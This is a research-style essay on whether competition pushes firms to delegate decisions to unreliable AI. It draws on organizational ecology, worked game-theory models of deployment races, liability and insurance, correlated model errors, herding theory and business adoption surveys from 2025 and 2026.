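Klein and Leffler note that firms gain more by cheating when new buyers have not heard of a firm's record or old ones forget it. If buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, the whole industry loses sales. Similarly, if customers blamed AI in general for a bad decision, a careless firm might bear only part of the damage to trust. Their model also assumes that the firm knows it is supplying poor quality. A manager who believes that an untested system works does not see using it as cutting corners, so concern for the firm's reputation restrains that manager much less.

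### Why established firms change slowly

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave another reason to expect competition to favor reliable firms. They helped found organizational ecology, the study of how kinds of organization spread and die out. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they argued that selection favors organizations that are reliable and accountable, meaning that they deliver consistent quality and can show how they used their resources and which decisions led to a result. Customers and investors may value these qualities more than efficiency. Organizations achieve them by repeating their routines, which also produces inertia by making the organizations hard to change.

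Hannan and Freeman predicted that an organization is more likely to fail when it changes its core, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. While it reorganizes, employees have to learn new roles and outsiders no longer know what to expect, so for a time it is as likely to fail as a new organization. A bank that replaces its loan officers with an AI system changes both its technology and its lines of authority, which is a much bigger change than giving the officers better software for reading documents.

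Hannan, László Pólos and Glenn Carroll later formalized the theory. *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003) models how a change in one unit forces changes in connected units, which force further changes elsewhere. *The Fog of Change* (2003) shows that managers who cannot see all these connections underestimate how long a reorganization will take and what it will cost, and so begin changes that harm the organization.

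A simple calculation, much cruder than their models, shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose each change requires an average of 0.8 further changes. The total is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 changes. A manager who sees only half of the connections would use 0.4 instead and expect 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 changes. For example, an insurer might automate its claims decisions and only then discover that its claims handlers had also been spotting fraud and training the underwriters.

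Current AI agents do not obviously meet Hannan and Freeman's standard. When Rabanser and colleagues ran the same tasks repeatedly, agents chose similar types of action but took them in different orders, which makes it harder to audit whether they followed the rules. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a firm that upgrades to a larger model may gain accuracy but lose consistency. But software can record every step it takes, which few loan officers do. Delegation could therefore make a firm less consistent but easier to hold to account.

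Tests of Hannan and Freeman's prediction about failure have had mixed results. In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (1991), Dawn Kelly and Terry Amburgey studied US airlines from the early 1960s to the mid-1980s. Older airlines were less likely to change their strategy, as the theory predicts, but airlines that changed core features were no more likely to fail. Airlines also tended to repeat the kinds of change they had made before, which suggests that change can become a routine. For much of this period, regulators controlled fares and routes and protected airlines from competition, so a risky change may have done less harm than it would elsewhere.

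Amburgey, Kelly and William Barnett got a result closer to the theory in *Resetting the Clock* (1993), a study of about a thousand Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries. Newspapers were more likely to fail just after a major change, especially if they were older, and the added risk faded with time. Neither study examined organizations that automated their decisions, so they support a general warning about reorganization more than any forecast about AI.

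### Constancy or improvement

The Red Queen theory, which Barnett later developed with Hansen, leads to nearly opposite advice. According to Hannan and Freeman, selection rewards firms that keep performing in the same dependable way. Barnett and Hansen think it rewards firms that keep improving because their rivals do. If a competitor starts approving loans in seconds, Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that a careful lender endangers itself by rebuilding its loan department, while the Red Queen theory implies that the lender is in danger if it leaves the department unchanged.

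Both could be right over different periods. Suppose a lender has a 3% chance of failing each year without automation. Automating its decisions raises that chance to 6% for three years and then lowers it to 2%. The lender's chance of surviving the first three years is 83% if it automates (0.94³) and 91% if it does not (0.97³). Its overall chance of survival with automation catches up only a little more than twelve years after the change. A researcher who followed such lenders for five years would conclude that change makes firms more likely to fail, but after thirty years would conclude the opposite.

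The inertia that delays the adoption of an unreliable AI system can also keep the system in place once a firm has adopted it. After the firm has dismissed its loan officers and rebuilt its other departments around the system, the system is part of the firm's core, and going back to human decisions would be another dangerous reorganization.

New firms can avoid the first reorganization. Hannan and Freeman thought industries change largely because new organizations replace old ones. A lender that starts with automated decisions has no loan officers to dismiss, but it has the usual weaknesses of a new firm, including no track record to persuade customers to trust it. If customers choose on price and speed anyway, such lenders could take over the market even if every established lender kept its human reviewers.

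## The view that market structure decides, with a worked model

Neither of the views above predicts which markets will lead firms to rush and which will lead them to wait. Some economists try to predict this from market structure, including how many customers the first firm to move keeps, how much of the harm each firm pays for and how similar the firms' systems are. Choi and colleagues model two developers, each deciding when to release an AI system.

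### Two firms and two periods

Each firm has a system that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system, and all other amounts are measured in units of this profit. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as the firm deploys it. The firm then pays liability *L* and withdraws the system. Two firms that deploy at the same time split the market, so each gets half the profit or pays half the liability.

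Each of two firms can deploy in the first period, or spend that period testing and deploy in the second. The test catches an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. If only one firm deploys early and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market after its rival enters, where *k* is more than half. The safety of the two systems has correlation ρ, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe). Firms weight second-period profits by δ.

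Suppose that the test is perfect (β = 1). A firm that waits then learns the truth without any risk, so deploying early teaches it nothing extra. For a firm alone in the market, the expected first-period profit from deploying early is

*Es* = (1 − λ) − λ*L*.

If *Es* is positive, both firms deploy early and are better off for it. If it is negative, the firms together would earn most by waiting, and the only reason to go early is to take customers from the rival. This works only if both systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise the firms never compete in the second period. The expected gain from preemption, or getting in first, is therefore

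*Ep* = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½).

Here (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the chance that both systems are safe, and *k* − ½ is the extra market share. Choi and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how this gain compares with the size of the expected early loss, |*Es*|:

- If *Ep* is larger than |*Es*|, each firm does better by deploying early whatever its rival does. Both deploy early, which is a race to the bottom.
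- If *Ep* is between half of |*Es*| and all of it, each firm wants to deploy early only if its rival does. Both may deploy early or both may wait, and neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Choi and colleagues attribute the early outcome to fear of missing out.
- If *Ep* is less than half of |*Es*|, both firms wait.

The half appears because two firms that deploy early split the market and therefore the expected loss. A firm thus expects to lose less from deploying early if its rival does too.

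### The game in numbers

Let λ = 0.2, *L* = 5, δ = 1, *k* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5. The expected early loss is 0.2, since *Es* = 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. Both systems are safe with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With probability 0.08, a given firm's system is safe and its rival's is not.

If both firms wait, each earns half the market when both systems are safe and all of it when only its own is safe, for an expected payoff of 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.44. If both deploy early, each bears half of the expected loss, or 0.1, and then earns the same 0.44, for a total of 0.34. If only one firm deploys early, it bears the whole expected loss of 0.2 and then earns 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.656, for a total of 0.456. Its waiting rival gets 0.72 × 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.224.

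| A firm's expected profit | Its rival waits | Its rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0.44 | 0.224 |
| It deploys early | 0.456 | 0.34 |

Deploying early is better in both columns, so both firms do it and earn 0.34 each instead of 0.44. The formula gives the same answer, since *Ep* = 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.216, which is slightly more than 0.2. A firm gains only 0.016 by moving first but loses 0.116 if it is left behind.

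Small changes in the market lead to different outcomes:

| Market | *Ep* | Expected early loss | Each firm's profit if both wait | Each firm's profit if both deploy early | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.216 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.34 | Both deploy early |
| Unrelated systems (ρ = 0) | 0.192 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.38 | Both deploy early or both wait |
| Smaller first-mover share (*k* = 0.6) | 0.072 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.34 | Both wait |
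| Higher liability (*L* = 10) | 0.216 | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.16 | Both wait |

With unrelated systems, a firm whose rival waits earns 0.48 by waiting and 0.472 by deploying early. If its rival deploys early, it earns 0.288 by waiting and 0.38 by deploying early too. Each firm therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so a believable assurance that the other will wait would be enough to stop the race. In the original example, an assurance would not help, because each firm would still gain by breaking it.

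Similar systems make a race more likely because a firm with a safe system can expect its rival's system to be safe too. The firm will therefore probably face a competitor in the second period, which makes a head start worth more.

A race occurs only when liability falls within a fairly narrow range. With the other numbers as in the original example, early deployment is profitable when liability is below 4, and even two firms that coordinated would choose it. Between 4 and about 5.1, competition makes both firms deploy early against their joint interest. Between 5.1 and about 6.2, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and above that both wait. Even if the first firm kept nearly the whole market, no race would occur above 7.6. In this model, competition matters when an error costs the firm somewhat more than early deployment is worth.

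### When firms wait too long

The model can also produce the opposite mistake, in which firms wait too long to deploy. If tests are imperfect, deploying a system is the surest way to find out whether it is safe, and a firm may prefer that its rival take the risk. For example, several hospitals might each wait for another to try a new system.

Suppose the two systems are perfectly correlated, the test catches 70% of unsafe systems, the first firm would keep only 60% of the market, and liability is 7. The systems still have a 20% chance of being unsafe, and both periods count equally. If both firms deploy early, each expects to lose 0.3 in the first period and earn 0.4 in the second, for a total of 0.1. If only one deploys early, it expects to lose 0.12 overall, while its rival watches the result and expects to earn 0.32. If both rely on tests instead, each expects to earn only 0.043, because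 an unsafe system sometimes passes.

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, so neither experiments, although both would earn more than twice as much if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning that the firms earn less than they could together. But society is better off when both firms wait if a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders and the two periods count about equally.

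Choi and colleagues also studied systems that are more likely than not to be unsafe, with liability equal to one period's profit. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the typical mistake changes from deploying too early to waiting too long. Above about 73%, no firm deploys in the first period, with or without competition. Better tests do not steadily reduce either mistake, because they change both what the firms should do together and what each gains by acting alone.

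### How much liability would be enough

Let *D* be the total harm that an unsafe system does to society and *C* the benefit that a safe one brings to consumers, beyond the firm's profit of 1. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues show that private and social incentives match when

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

The firm should pay for less than the full harm because it receives less than the full benefit. If it paid for all the harm, it would sometimes hold back a system society would want. If *D* is 10 and *C* is 1, the right liability is 5.

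The first worked example used that liability, and both firms still deployed early. Early deployment by both is worth 1.36 to society, compared with 1.76 if both wait, counting consumers' benefits and all the harm. A liability rule that would be exactly right for a monopolist therefore fails to stop a race between two firms. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages and encouraging more varied systems, but they doubt that governments can do enough of either. They think direct regulation of risky deployments may be justified.

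Raising liability above 6.2 would also stop this race. If the test were perfect, society would lose nothing, because both firms would later deploy only safe systems. With a poor test, liability could be set too high. If the test catches half of unsafe systems and liability is 10, a single firm expects to lose money whether it deploys at once or tests first, so it never deploys, even though immediate deployment would have been worth 1.2 to society. *The Suicide Region* (2025), a model of a race between developers, likewise derives a minimum liability above which waiting becomes worthwhile again.

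Courts would find the alignment rule hard to apply because they rarely measure how much consumers gain from a product. They normally try to make the injurer pay for the victim's loss. In this model, the firm would then pay too much if every victim sued and won, and too little where few victims can trace their loss to the firm.

A judgment-proof firm lacks the assets to pay its full liability. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such a firm also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

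Suppose a court would set liability at 5 but a start-up has assets of only 3, making it judgment-proof for the rest. Its expected profit from deploying early is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it would do so even without a rival. This can lead a better-funded competitor to deploy early too. In the example with unrelated systems, two firms that could each pay 5 might both have waited and earned 0.48. If one of them is the start-up, the other earns 0.38 by following and 0.288 by waiting, so it follows.

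### Whether insurers leave the losses with adopters

Insurance changes how much liability affects a firm's decision to deploy AI. Suppose a firm faces liability of 5 and has a policy that covers 4 of it, at a premium that does not depend on how the firm uses AI. The firm then decides as if liability were 1, and early deployment looks very profitable. If the insurer instead charges firms that use untested systems their expected claims, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the firm's expected cost returns to what it was without insurance. Insurance therefore preserves the incentive for caution if the insurer can tell a tested system from an untested one and prices accordingly.

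Until recently, many business policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered AI-related losses by default. Insurers call this "silent" coverage. PropertyCasualty360 reported in October 2025 that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, was filing new generative AI exclusions in many states, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional exclusions. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third applies to injuries and damage caused by a firm's products or completed work.

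These exclusions matter most to firms whose AI systems could hurt someone or damage property. The ISO forms change little for purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused loan, because general liability policies usually do not cover them anyway. Policies for professional errors are more relevant to those losses. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for those policies and for policies that protect directors and people who manage others' money. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI, and even from a firm's failure to notice that content from someone else was made with AI.

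It is less clear how many adopters now bear these losses themselves. In July 2026, Insurance Journal quoted Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, as saying that insurers were filing to use the ISO forms but nobody yet knew how widely they would apply them. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the forms and did not know either. McMullin expected rapid adoption, but noted that broad exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive and that some competitors might cover AI for an extra premium. Insurers therefore face competitive pressure too, which may lead them to cover risks they cannot yet measure.

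The exclusions' wording is also open to dispute. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes any trained system able to create "content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies, but a lender could argue that a program producing only a credit score does not. McMullin said that no leading court case had yet settled how to read the exclusions. The law firm Fenwick compares AI risk to cyber risk, which insurers first covered without naming it, then excluded, and finally covered under separate policies. If AI follows that path, adopters may bear more of the losses for a few years and then pay premiums that reflect how they use it.

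An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy firm more careful because the firm has to pay for the harm itself. For the start-up with assets of 3, the exclusion raises liability only to 3, and its victims can no longer collect from the insurer.

### From developers to the firms that use AI

Choi and colleagues wrote about developers, so their results apply to adopters only under certain conditions. The first is that an early adopter must keep the customers it wins. Developers may have a lasting lead because their users' data improves the model, or because their best models help them build the next ones. A firm that rents a model benefits less in these ways, since its data may improve a product that its rivals can also buy. Its lead has to come from customers who are slow to leave, which is plausible for bank accounts but much less so for parcel deliveries, where *k* may be close to one half.

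The adopter's errors must also become known. In the model, everyone knows after one period whether a deployed system is safe. If a lender's system wrongly refuses good borrowers and nobody finds out, the lender has no reason to withdraw the system, and rivals learn nothing by waiting.

The model also assumes that the firm can stop using the system. Suppose a single firm with the original numbers cannot withdraw an unsafe system and pays for its failures in both periods. Its expected profit from early deployment falls from 0.6 to −0.4. A firm that foresees this should be more cautious than the model predicts, but a firm that dismisses its staff before realizing it cannot withdraw the system will do more harm.

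Finally, the adopter has to bear a cost when the system fails. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models adopters directly and finds that when they bear this cost, competition can push them to invest in safety. In the model, one provider sells a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The firms bear the cost of all accidents, through penalties or damage to their reputation, and can reduce accidents by investing in further safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, which lets it take business from its rivals.

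Tsoy's formulas illustrate the effect for two firms that sell similar services. With a market size of 1,000 and a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, each firm earns 31.9 if both have a cost per unit, including accidents, of 0.5. Suppose that safety training would lower this cost to 0.4. If only one firm trains its system, it earns 56.7 before paying for the training and its rival earns 24.0. If both train, each earns 45.9 before paying. Training therefore raises a firm's earnings by at least about 22, whatever its rival does. If it costs 18, both firms pay for it and end up with 27.9 each, less than they started with, while customers get a safer service at a lower price.

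In Tsoy's model, competing adopters also race, but toward safety, and they generally invest more in it than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. These results concern frequent, low-impact errors, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. They apply much better to a chatbot that gives bad advice about canceling a booking than to a system that sets drug doses, where the harm from one rare error may outweigh years of savings. The two models are therefore compatible. Competition can lead firms to reduce the errors they see and pay for every week, yet still deploy AI before it is reliable enough to avoid a rare, serious failure that none of them has experienced.

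### When rivals buy the same model

Adopters' failures are correlated partly because they buy the same systems. Two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system, for example, share its faults. In the first worked example, the expected number of unsafe systems is 0.4 whatever the correlation, but the chance that both are unsafe is 4% if they are unrelated, 12% at ρ = 0.5 and 20% if they are identical. The model adds up the harm from each failure, but two failures at once may be worse than two separate ones, because customers of one failed firm cannot switch to the other. The model may therefore understate the danger of correlated failure.

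Using a different model may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In another set of 349, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that firms may become more alike as each buys a better system.

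Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so the 20% figure does not measure how many the models wrongly rejected.

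Forecasting tests support the same conclusion. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. By the usual formula, *n* forecasters with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

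These correlations probably overstate how far the models share faults. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both are wrong by the same amount, although neither has made a mistake. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models may also agree only because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, so the measured excess of agreement depends on how much agreement one expected.

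None of these figures is a direct estimate of ρ either. They measure how often models err on the same question, while ρ describes whether two firms' whole systems are unsafe together. A fault in a shared model would affect both firms, but a fault in how one firm connected the model to its patient records would not. Two firms using the same model could therefore have a ρ close to 1 for faults in the model and close to 0 for faults in how each firm connected it.

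### Whether more rivals make it worse

Choi and colleagues consider only two firms. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens as the number grows. Their firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

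UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* gives Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it competed, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Few adopters of AI are in that position. If one hospital's system sets a wrong dose, the hospital across town is unharmed. The argument fits better where one firm's failure spreads to the others, as in a financial crash.

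Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk also depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago News, firms with few competitors may spend part of any extra resources on safety. One firm can also help by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. In other models, competitors interact repeatedly and can reward each other's restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which endless racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain.

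Competition can also cause too much automation even when the AI works perfectly. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), workers are also customers, so replacing them reduces firms' sales. Suppose that a worker costs $100 a day, AI does the same job for $30, and each dismissal reduces daily spending on the industry's products by $35. The firms together gain $35 a day from each replacement. But if there are two firms, the one that dismisses the worker bears only half of the lost sales, so it gains $52.50. Under the paper's assumption that each further task is harder to automate, the two firms automate 1.5 times as much as would be best for them jointly. As the number of firms grows, this ratio approaches 2.

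The basic model leaves out reliability, so evidence that firms have automated too much does not by itself show that their systems were unreliable. The example also assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them. That may be reasonable for a whole economy, but not for a single industry such as trucking, because the drivers it lays off were never a large share of its customers.

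### How people play the race

Models assume that firms calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people recruited online played the part of companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, but could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

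Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The result in the title came from later, exploratory analysis. Among players who had last chosen safely against a safe opponent, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and only after adjusting for the player's first choice. Among those who had last chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimate went in the opposite direction. Falling behind may make people take more risks, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

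It also cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every player had a rival. Unsafe development earned players more in every round whatever the rival did, so some people might have chosen it even without one. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game leaves out the harm to others that makes early deployment a public problem.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races with three to five players, the models did not become steadily more or less safe as the group grew. GPT-5-nano took more risks when last (33%) than when leading (20%), but the order reversed when the instructions described its chief executive as a risk-taker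 (50% when last, 63% when leading). A firm that asked a language model how fast to deploy could therefore get an answer that depended largely on the model and the wording of the question.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

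The clearest pattern among the human players was that they responded to each other. If a player was level with a rival and had been playing safely, the odds of that player choosing unsafe development were 80% to 90% higher after the rival had done so. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret this as a defensive response to a rival that is gaining ground. But players could see the rival's choice and earnings as well as its position, so some may have copied a choice that seemed profitable.

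## Whether firms are forced or are following one another

A lender that automates loan approvals soon after a rival may be trying to keep its customers, or its managers may assume that the rival knows something they don't. Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, divide theories of business imitation into two groups. In rivalry-based theories, firms copy competitors to keep up with them or to limit rivalry. In information-based theories, they follow firms that seem better informed. Only the rivalry-based theories fit the claim that competition forces firms to delegate. Boards and investors may also press a firm to adopt AI even when it has lost no customers.

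The motives are hard to tell apart from the outside, and a firm can have several. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* examined Japanese soft-drink makers that kept duplicating each other's new products. It tried to distinguish the two kinds of theory and found support for both.

### Copying under uncertainty

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main reason organizations in the same field become alike. Governments and other powerful bodies press organizations to conform, and members of a profession bring the same methods wherever they work. Organizations also copy one another when they are unsure what to do. This process, which DiMaggio and Powell call mimetic, is the most relevant of the three to AI whose reliability nobody has established. A small bank that cannot test a loan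 system properly may take a large bank's purchase as evidence that the system works.

Copying can spread a bad system even if every firm reasons correctly. Suppose many lenders each pilot the same system, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good system passes 70% of pilots and a bad one passes 30%. Lenders see whether earlier lenders adopted the system but not how their pilots went, and a lender with evenly balanced evidence follows its own pilot. If the first two lenders adopt the system, the third can infer that the system passed both of their pilots. Even if the third lender's own pilot fails, two passes and one failure leave a 70% chance that the system is good, so it adopts too. Every later lender reasons the same way, so a thousand lenders may rely on the evidence of two pilots.

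Economists call this an information cascade. With these numbers, a bad system eventually takes over about 16% of the time (0.09/(0.09 + 0.49)), even though no lender has lost a customer. The cascade is easily broken. If the third lender published its failed pilot, a fourth lender whose pilot also failed would know of two passes and two failures, and would not adopt. The cascade would also end once lenders noticed bad loans, so this kind of copying should last longest where errors are rare or hidden.

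*Herding Through Booms and Busts*, by Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, applies similar reasoning in a model of the whole economy. Investors in the model do not know how productive a new technology is, so they rely on both their own information and what they see other investors do. A boom and bust can follow when the technology is unproductive but the early information happens to be unusually optimistic.

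### Managers who prefer to be wrong together

Managers may also copy a decision that they privately think is wrong. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that this can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the labor market, even though it is inefficient for society. In the paper's model, capable managers tend to receive similar information, so a manager who does what others did looks capable. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that such herding does not generally require capable managers to receive similar information, so it could occur in more situations.

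Suppose a chief executive thinks that automated loan approvals have a 60% chance of failing badly, but every rival has adopted them. If she automates and they fail, all the lenders will have made the same mistake, and she has a 10% chance of losing her job. If she keeps her loan officers and automation succeeds, she alone will have been wrong, and the chance is 50%. Her overall risk of losing her job is therefore 6% if she automates (0.6 × 10%) and 20% if she keeps the officers (0.4 × 50%). Ignoring any credit she would get for being right alone, keeping the officers would be safer for her only if she thought failure more than 83% likely.

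The stock market can have a similar effect. Brandenburger and Polak, in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (1996), showed that managers who care about the current share price may do what the market thinks best instead of acting on their own better information. This can happen even when many firms face the same decision and each has private information about it. If investors were convinced that automation is profitable, a chief executive with disappointing pilot results might automate anyway.

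Managers can also delay correcting a mistake to protect their reputations. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) models managers who keep bad projects going because abandoning them would look like an admission of poor judgment. When a public shock forces a few firms to abandon their projects, many others use the opportunity to abandon theirs, including some that the shock did not affect. A manager with a disappointing AI system might likewise wait for a well-publicized failure elsewhere before abandoning it.

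In these models, concern for reputation makes firms act alike, but whether they all adopt AI too fast or all adopt it slowly depends on what other firms are doing. If most lenders keep their loan officers, the executive who dismisses hers takes the greater personal risk.

### What executives report

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025, and 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind "drives investment in some technologies" before they clearly understand the value those technologies bring. This is limited evidence of a race to hand decisions to AI, because the statement concerns investment in technologies whose value is unclear, rather than delegation to AI that is unreliable. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions before it knows how to use them fits the description but may endanger nobody. Only 37% thought it better to be "fast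 and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology. In the same survey, 66% of leaders in the UK and Ireland felt they had to take more risks than their rivals to stay ahead (IBM, *2025 CEO study*, 2025).

A newer survey for Microsoft only partly supports the headline of ITPro's article about it, *Microsoft says fear of falling behind is driving an AI arms race*. The article reports that 84% of UK organizations used AI for competitive advantage, up from 40% in 2025, but that almost a quarter of leaders worried that competitors were adopting it faster. The survey covered 1,000 senior decision-makers and came out in January 2026, according to Nasstar's *The AI skills gap uncovered*. Both IBM and Microsoft sell AI to the kinds of firms they surveyed.

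The most direct evidence of mistaken beliefs about how many businesses use AI comes from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. Researchers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and interviewed 100 of them at length. Many adopters in the long interviews said their main reason for using AI was to stay competitive. They believed that most businesses used AI and that they would be "falling behind" without it, but only 16% of businesses were using it. A very small transport and storage firm told interviewers that "everyone seems to be using it", although 90% of businesses in that sector neither used AI nor had plans to.

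A large information and communication company that called AI "imperative to survival" was more accurate, as 43% of businesses in its sector used it. Motives also differed in the telephone survey, where 65% of current and prospective users said they wanted greater efficiency or productivity. Efficiency and competition may overlap as motives, because a firm can seek efficiency in order to compete. But the interviewees who spoke of falling behind had not necessarily lost any business.

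### How many rivals really use AI

A manager who overestimates how many rivals use AI can easily find a figure that seems to confirm the estimate, because headline adoption rates differ widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains why they differ. The consultancy McKinsey asks people about their own organizations, and 36% of its respondents work for organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, counts the businesses in its own data that paid for an AI product.

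Official statistics count many more small firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, give later results from the same survey. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a similar survey in the UK. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues instead surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

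| Source | Who counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, early October 2026 | US businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Willison, October 2026 | The same, for firms with 250 or more employees, averaged over six surveys | 40.7% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK businesses with 10 or more employees that use at least one AI technology | 35% |
| Ramp, in Benaich, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
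| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Firms whose executives report active use | 69% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich, May–June 2026 | Respondents' organizations that regularly use AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Comparisons over time also need care. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function, so part of the apparent jump comes from the wording. Willison notes that the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" since October 19, 2026, following an executive order.

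Even the lower figures are weak evidence that firms are delegating decisions to AI. ONS found that only 10% of UK firms using AI used it extensively. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, based on US Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking and 2% reported none, though staff may have used AI without their technology managers' knowledge.

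VentureBeat, a technology news site, claims in *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* that boards and vendors use inflated figures for AI adoption to make technical leaders move faster. If so, a manager may be under real pressure to keep up with rivals, even though most of them have not adopted AI as widely as the figures suggest.

### A retreat in the summer of 2026

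VentureBeat's own surveys come closer to measuring delegation. They asked whether firms let AI agents change live systems based only on automated tests, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among firms that deploy such agents, the share already allowing this for some changes or building toward it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

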